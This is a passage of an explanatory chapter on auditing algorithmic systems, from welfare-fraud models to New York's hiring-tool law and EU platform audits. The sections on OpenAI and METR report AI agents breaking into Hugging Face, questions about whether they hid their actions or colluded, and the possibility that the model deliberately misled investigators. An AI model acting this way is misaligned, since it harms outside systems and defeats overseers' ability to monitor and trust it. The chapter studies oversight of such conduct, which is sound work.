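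The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than people born in the Netherlands. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the gap on past cases largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city abandoned it.

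Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, because the model flagged few applications. Even so, the pilot shows that a model that is fair on past records can fail on new applicants. The city learned this only because it ran a trial and was willing to stop. The recipients' council had opposed the project for a different reason. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects at all, and reweighting the data could not have addressed that objection.

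### One cause among several

Investigators usually test a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. In Robodebt, several failures pass this test. The unlawful debts would not have existed if the department had used real fortnightly income, if ministers had received the lawyers' warning and acted on it, or if staff had kept checking with employers. It is more useful to ask which failure would have been easiest to prevent and who had the power to prevent it. Asking what share of the harm belongs to the software makes little sense, because each failure was necessary for the harm to occur.

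Causation is even harder to establish for individuals. The royal commission heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after learning of debts. A debt notice may contribute to a death without being its only cause, and no comparison group can establish what would have happened to one person without the notice.

In all such accounts, hindsight makes events look tidier than they did at the time. An inquiry picks out the memo that turned out to be right from the thousands that officials received that year. The Robodebt evidence holds up fairly well against this objection. The warnings were in writing, came from lawyers whose job was to give them, and continued for years, which makes them much stronger evidence than a single worried email.

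Famous cases are also hard to generalise from, because inquiries follow disasters. Field studies have the opposite bias, because they depend on agencies that let researchers in. Cheng and colleagues thank Allegheny County for its openness and note that many agencies are reluctant to share even public information. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped commercial child-welfare tools after short trials because of high error rates and secrecy, and a study of either might have been much less reassuring. Case studies show how a harm can arise, but estimating how often it does requires a sample of systems that weren't selected because of a scandal or an agency's openness.

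### Audits by users and communities

People often notice a harm before auditors do. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Hong Shen and colleagues studied cases in which ordinary users found and investigated faults in software they used every day. Typically someone notices something odd and posts about it, and others then test possible explanations. If enough people pay attention, the company may respond.

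In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic previews seemed to crop black people out of pictures. Thousands joined in, and many uploaded long images with a white face at one end and a black face at the other. Some swapped the positions or changed the background to rule out other causes, much as a professional auditor would. Twitter had tested the software before launch and reported no bias. When its researchers tested it again in 2021, they found that it departed from equal treatment by 4 per cent in favour of white people and 8 per cent in favour of women. The company stopped automatically cropping most pictures.

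The users were right that there was a problem, but the most widely shared examples suggested a much larger bias than Twitter measured. People mostly share striking results, so a collection of posts can't give an error rate.

Researchers have since built tools to make such audits more systematic. *End-User Audits* (2022), by Michelle Lam and colleagues, describes a tool for auditing software that detects abusive comments. A user rates a small set of comments, the tool predicts how she would rate thousands more, and she looks for places where the software's ratings differ from those predictions. Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found some problems that experts already knew about and others that had received little attention, such as the software's tendency to flag slurs that a community has reclaimed. Because the predictions can be wrong, the user still needs to check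 the differences by reading the comments herself.

Communities can also act before a system is in use. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* reports that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to predict which children might end up in the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. No professional auditor could have prevented the harm so early, because there was no product to test yet.

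This work takes time, and the people who do it are often those the system treats worst. A user who tests whether software handles slurs against her own group has to read them. Companies get the results for free and can ignore them. Even formal studies don't always pay participants. At the county office's request, Cheng and colleagues did not pay the 13 Allegheny workers who took part in their study. In 2021 Twitter did offer prizes for finding further bias in its cropping software, but the users who had raised the problem a year earlier had worked unpaid. The top award of $3,500 went to a graduate student.

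## Inspecting an organisation's documents and practices

Twitter said it had tested its cropping software for bias before launch. The users who later found a bias could not check this claim, because they did not know which pictures the company had tested, who saw the results or who decided they were good enough. To find out, an auditor has to read the company's documents and question its staff.

Tests can't answer most questions about an organisation's conduct. A test can show that hiring software rejects too many women, but it can't show whether anyone considered that risk before launch, who approved the release or whether earlier complaints changed anything. It also can't show when a company learned of a problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not know about it for a week, according to Fortune (2026), citing the company's own report.

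Records that people made at the time are usually the best evidence. Suppose a company claims to have fixed its hiring software after applicants complained that it marked them down for career breaks. The auditor can start from one complaint and look for the resulting change in the product's requirements, code and test results. If the only record of a response is the minutes of a meeting, probably nothing changed. Dates matter too, since a risk assessment written after the launch can't have influenced the decision to launch.

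US law already requires medical device makers to keep a trail like this. At each stage of development, they must document what they designed, how they checked it and what they changed, and keep the evidence in a "design history file".

### An internal audit from start to finish

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a five-stage procedure for internal audits of AI. The procedure combines the design history file with methods from aerospace and finance. A dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch and judges it against the company's own declared principles.

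| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it might harm | Product requirements and a statement of principles from the product team; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, interview notes and a first failure analysis |
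| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | A checklist, a datasheet describing the training data and a model card describing the model |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed | Test results and a chart that ranks the risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on the launch | A plan for fixing problems, a design history file and a summary report |

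The failure analysis, a standard tool in safety engineering, lists the ways a product could go wrong and helps the auditors decide what to test first.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented example, in which a photo booth company wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the auditors expect little harm beyond annoying or excluding some customers.

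During mapping, they work out who those customers might be. Some autistic people express emotion differently, and in some cultures people don't smile for formal photographs. The booth could fail these customers even if the software detected every smile correctly.

The auditors then collect the records. The developers trained the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. According to the datasheet, 77.8 per cent of the people in it are 45 or younger and 85.8 per cent are darker-skinned. The second figure is probably the share who are lighter-skinned, since most of the celebrities in CelebA are white. The apparent mistake illustrates a weakness of this stage. Auditors can use a checklist to confirm that a datasheet exists, but somebody has to look at the photographs to find out whether it is right. The model card also includes a warning that people might misuse the software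 by treating a smile as a sign of happiness.

In the testing stage, the auditors try the software on difficult pictures chosen with the failure analysis in mind. It performs worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the company's principle of fairness. It also handles images of faces, which raises a privacy risk. The auditors rank each risk as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity.

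Finally, the auditors and engineers agree on remedies. They might retrain the model on more varied faces, tell customers how the booth stores their pictures, and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The company could then approve the product. The paper also describes a second hypothetical product, a tool that screens for child abuse, and suggests that the company might have to delay or cancel it.

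The file lets a later auditor trace each remedy back to a test, a predicted failure and a principle. Someone who tested only the finished booth might find that it worked badly for older customers, but would have to guess whether the developers had known.

The paper doesn't report a trial of the procedure on a real product. It also doesn't specify how similar the error rates for different groups must be before launch, so two teams could follow every step and reach opposite decisions. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine and will find it hard to stay objective.

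### A year at AstraZeneca

The drug company AstraZeneca published ethical principles for data and AI in 2020. In 2021, an outside firm audited the company to assess whether its practices matched those principles. The auditors looked at how the company governed AI as a whole, and examined some individual projects in more depth. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They followed its internal work on the audit, talked to the staff involved, and published their findings in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

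Earlier research on audits of this kind mostly studied ways to measure or display a system's performance. But managers of any large company would recognise the main difficulties at AstraZeneca. One was deciding what to audit. A drug company can use AI to search for new molecules, plan clinical trials and sort job applications, and there is no clear line between AI and ordinary statistics. Auditors using a broad definition of AI would spend much of their time on harmless tools, but a narrow definition could lead them to miss a risky model because its owners think of it as a spreadsheet.

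AstraZeneca also found it hard to agree on common standards because it is decentralised. Units that handle patient records work under different rules from units that sell medicines. A single detailed rulebook would suit some units badly, but if each unit wrote its own, an auditor would find the units hard to compare. The company also had to explain the principles to its staff and persuade them to change how they worked. It struggled to measure whether any of this led to better outcomes.

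The study covered a single wealthy company that had chosen to be audited and was funding Mökander's doctorate. Those circumstances would tend to produce a flattering account, so the study probably doesn't exaggerate the difficulties.

Other companies would also find it hard to measure outcomes, because inspection mostly produces evidence about conduct. An inspector can establish that a review took place, that the reviewers read a warning and that a particular manager approved the release anyway. But a company's files mainly record what its own staff planned, did and noticed. The people affected by the product usually work or live elsewhere, and many never contact the company.

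For example, the manufacturer's files on the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited could have stated clearly that it predicted cost and included sound tests of its accuracy. A good inspector would have asked whether cost was a reasonable substitute for medical need, but would have needed the patients' health records to find out. Careless paperwork is equally weak evidence of harm, since a badly documented product may work well for everyone.

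### Developer, model and application

*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Floridi, proposes that auditors separately examine the company that develops a language model, the model before its release, and each application built on it.

An audit of the developer covers its procedures, including who is responsible for which decisions and how staff manage risks. An audit of the model tests properties such as accuracy, robustness and security. An audit of an application checks whether a particular product is lawful and does what its makers intended, and then examines how it affects its users over time.

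A developer can pass an audit of its documents and practices and still produce a poor model. For example, it might assess every risk on schedule but release a model that invents facts.

A model that passes an audit can still become part of an unfair application. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, racial gaps appeared once the researchers added details about the employer to a simple prompt. An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have passed those models. An employer whose software added such details could then have rejected people because of their race, and nobody would have noticed until someone audited that software.

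A pass for one application also doesn't cover another that uses the same model. A chatbot that advises on medicines needs to be much more accurate than one that answers questions about opening hours. A pass may not last for the same application either, because the developer can update the underlying model the following week.

Auditors can still use one another's findings. A model auditor can learn from the developer's records what the training data contained, and an application auditor can use weaknesses found in the model to decide where to look. But this depends on companies sharing their reports, and a small firm that rents a model from a large developer may have little power to demand them. The proposal also depends on better measurement, since researchers still disagree about how to test for qualities such as truthfulness.

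### How sure an auditor can be

Auditors who inspect a company also need to tell readers how much they relied on the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of organisations that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
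| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Independent checks on more of what the company says, across its systems and procedures | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
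| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a serious attempt to mislead the auditor | That the company has not materially deceived her | Not yet feasible |

Higher assurance levels require more evidence for the same claim. Suppose a developer says it monitors all its AI agents. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and watch a demonstration. At AAL-2, she might also examine the logs and interview the people who respond to alerts. To reach the highest level, she would need some assurance that the logs were complete and that nobody had prepared them for her visit.

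Depending on the level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, and to know how the company allocates its computing power. They also want audits to cover models used only inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in later supported this recommendation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible was "an internal-only research model prototype", so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it.

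The paper recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. A conclusion about a company's safety procedures might last a year, while one about a model could be out of date within days. This seems more useful than a fixed term, such as the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but someone has to notice the change and withdraw the finding.

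Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or might be paid to do so, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They therefore have an interest in more auditing, though they also call for an independent body to discipline auditors. The scale is still useful. For instance, stating the level of each audit that Illinois will require would help readers tell a document review from a real investigation.

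### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three took no payment, but they worked under an agreement with OpenAI, so this was a contracted audit.

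The agreement, reached on 29 July 2026, listed seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had encouraged the behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had suggested for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

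The investigation's scope excluded three other topics on METR's earlier list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

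Because of these limits, the investigation dealt mostly with the agents' conduct and hardly at all with the company's. It couldn't establish who had approved the test, whether anyone had foreseen the danger or whether the incident had changed anything. On those questions, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings.

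The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for six days in total. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used, and spoke at some length with nine researchers.

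To check that the data was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same check on almost any records an auditee supplies, if she has a second source to compare them with. Wijk and colleagues say that they expanded and revised their report significantly after each extra visit. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they would have published a less reliable account.

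Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI. But the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators took some time to notice. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Having a different company's model check at least a sample would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

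OpenAI could redact parts of the report, but not the investigators' description of the scope and general terms of their work. They report one redaction, of some detail about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They say the report mentions any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers at least know about these edits, though they can't tell how much the edits softened the report.

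### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low, and asks METR to review them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In a review from March 2026, METR (2026) also drew on its own tests of the model. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review because it expected Anthropic to update the public report, and it listed the differences between the versions.

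Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in some cases of misalignment.

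In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could look for gaps in the reasoning, but could not check whether the monitoring worked as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

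Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

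METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but the most important part of its review concerns why it is low. The risk may stay low with the next model if the safeguards work, but if it is low only because current models can't do enough damage, the conclusion could fail as soon as Anthropic trains a better one. Auditors should therefore say whether they accept the auditee's reasons as well as its conclusion.

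On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before this announcement and did not have that access.

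On 5 November, METR published two results from a high-access assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an "early warning threshold" for AI that speeds up AI research. Having a specific threshold to check allows an inspector to disagree with the company on a definite point while accepting the overall conclusion.

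The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that deeper access can lead to less public disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot assessment earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, those companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster.

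METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

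## What happened when laws required audits

Anthropic chose to let METR's reviewers in, but a law that requires audits should also cover companies that would never invite an auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, which applies to hiring software, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

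### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose whom to hire or promote must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the detailed requirements, doesn't oblige employers to offer one, though some lawyers describe the provision as a right to opt out.

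The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

That just meets the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, but the rule is only a rough guide to which cases deserve a closer look. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break the law by using a neutral-looking test that shuts out one group without measuring what the job requires. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency that enforces this doctrine, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it.

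Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, at 0.8 or any other value. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaching Local Law 144, though the applicants might still sue under discrimination law.

The culture-fit example also uses a different calculation, because the software scores people rather than selecting them. For such tools, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 per cent for men and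 4 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and publish the group's numbers. In another of the city's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The software selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Such an unstable ratio is poor evidence of bias, but leaving it out gives the smallest groups the least protection from the audit.

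### Why a missing report proves little

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as job applicants would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues found no audit report for about 95 per cent of the employers, but they couldn't tell how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. It may also have commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell why a report is missing.

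The main cause is the city's definition of the software covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer bases 40 per cent of its decision on the software's score, 40 per cent on an interview and 20 per cent on experience. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. If the employer instead gave the score 45 per cent and the interview 35 per cent, it would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

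Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might provide evidence for one. An employer with bad results might prefer to risk the fine, so the published audits are probably not typical. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to withhold results may help explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

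### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations, including about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry survey, more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though not all of it would fall under the law.

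In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above that level. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If 4 per cent of ratios fall below 0.8 independently of one another, an audit with 20 ratios has about a 56 per cent chance of having at least one below that level.

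All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern, and some may reflect chance in small groups.

The audits also used different kinds of data. About 75 per cent of the reports relied on records from actual use, as the city prefers. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few records, and the researchers couldn't identify the source in the remaining 9 per cent. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the results can't show whether the hiring software does. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

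Real records can mislead too, because the rule lets auditors combine data from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, all about tools made by HireVue. Combined data might explain the identical figures, but a reader of JetBlue's report couldn't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue. If one employer set a much harsher cut-off than the others, the combined average could hide the effect.

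Some auditors departed from the city's definitions. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86 per cent of the audits.

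Auditors and vendors also made claims that the evidence didn't support. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

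In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete information. The city requires auditors to report how many applicants have missing information but leaves them out of the impact ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between

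s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower figure also assumes that the software rejected them all, while the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the selection rate of the most selected group, which the method holds fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 27 per cent (40/150), if none of the 50 were selected, to 60 per cent (90/150), if all were. The men's rate would still be 50 per cent, so the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with both severe discrimination against women and a modest advantage for them.

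In the New York audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions. The researchers caution that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. They doubt this assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Both figures show how often the published data are too incomplete to determine whether a tool breaks the four-fifths rule. They don't estimate how many tools break it.

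An auditor could narrow the range without learning anyone's race. The employer usually knows how many of the 50 unknown applicants the software selected, but the law doesn't require the employer to publish that figure. If the software selected 20 of them and all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 60/150 and their ratio would still be 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the selection rate for unknown applicants and the resulting range.

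### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the city's system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would probably have brought in few complaints, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score.

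The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had published the results. Nobody has ruled on the 17, and one company may account for several of them, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help with the reviews.

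The choice of companies was a more basic weakness. The department took the 32 companies from lists compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. The department could therefore find badly done audits, but not employers that had never had an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Most of the test complaints never reached the department, so its lack of evidence is weak reassurance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways to find violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential problems the state had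 found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they have an interest in it because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's study.

### What New York could repair

The failures had different causes, so no single reform would deal with them all. The table pairs the main failures with possible remedies, most of which Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

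| Failure | Main source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can decide that the law doesn't cover them | The rule | Define the covered software more broadly |
| An audit of scores can miss a gap at the employer's real cut-off | The rule | Measure gaps across the whole range of scores |
| Nobody knows the race or sex of many applicants | The data | Publish a range for each ratio |
| Invented scores reveal nothing about the tool | The rule and the auditor | Set standards for test data |
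| Auditors announce a "pass" on weak evidence | The auditor | Publish guidelines for verdicts |
| Missing reports go unnoticed | The rule and the enforcer | Make employers register an audit before using a tool |

Better auditors would have prevented the random scores and the unjustified passes, but they couldn't have audited employers that never hired them. More inspectors would help with those employers, but even an inspector who proved that software was unfairly rejecting black applicants couldn't use Local Law 144 to stop it.

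The city could fix some of this without a new law. The narrow definition, the use of the median, the 2 per cent exclusion and the permission to use test data all come from the department's own rule, which it can amend. It doesn't appear to be planning to do so. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules it intends to make between July 2026 and June 2027, and none of them covers hiring tools.

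Enforcement has changed more than the rule. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

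The department may have stronger powers than early studies supposed. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's review treated such investigations as allowed and rarely used. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. With an employer's internal records, an inspector could check how much weight the employer gave a score, which neither the students nor the job applicants could do.

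New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change private employers' duties. Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York's audit law. From October 2027, its employers will have to tell people when such software influences a decision, but won't have to commission an audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives companies some reason to test anyway.

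### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of employers exempting themselves. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets all its duties under the Act, including those on handling reports of illegal content, labeling advertisements and reducing risks to society.

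Unlike a New York bias audit, this one must end with an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the recommendations, or justifies not doing so and describes what it will do instead. It must publish this report and the audit report, though it may remove confidential material.

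Under the Commission's detailed rules, the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. So a platform that mislabels some advertisements gets the same overall opinion as one that fails every duty in the Act. A reader who wants to know whether children are safe on a platform has to find the conclusion on the duty to protect them and see how the auditor reached it.

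The first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote many of them. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a comparison of four reports. EY also audited Pinterest, Snapchat and several Google services, as the references in *Doing Audits Right* (2025) show.

How well these firms can judge compliance depends heavily on the duty. One duty that *Beyond the Checkbox* selected for comparison, Article 38, requires a platform to offer users at least one version of its feed that isn't based on profiling them. An auditor can easily confirm that the option exists, but reading the platform's description of its feed won't show her whether the option works. To find that out, she could inspect the code and data behind the feed, or switch the option on for sock puppets with very different histories and compare their feeds.

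Compliance with other duties is harder to test. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce serious risks, such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing, through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Act sets no limit on how much harm may remain, so two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree. New York's law, by contrast, gives auditors a formula but no standard for judging the result.

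*Doing Audits Right* discusses how sampling and legal analysis of the content itself could make some audit conclusions firmer. Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a platform handles reports of illegal posts. She could read its policy and interview the moderators, or she could draw 1,000 reported posts at random and have lawyers judge each one. If the lawyers found that the platform had decided 100 of them wrongly, she could estimate its error rate at 10 per cent, give or take about two points. She would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable, but the platform and its critics would have a measured figure to discuss.

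The Commission also investigates platforms itself, and its decisions can be used to check the auditors' work. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. All three breaches concerned fairly specific duties, and outsiders could see much of the evidence. The case took two years, so a yearly audit could in principle have warned the public sooner.

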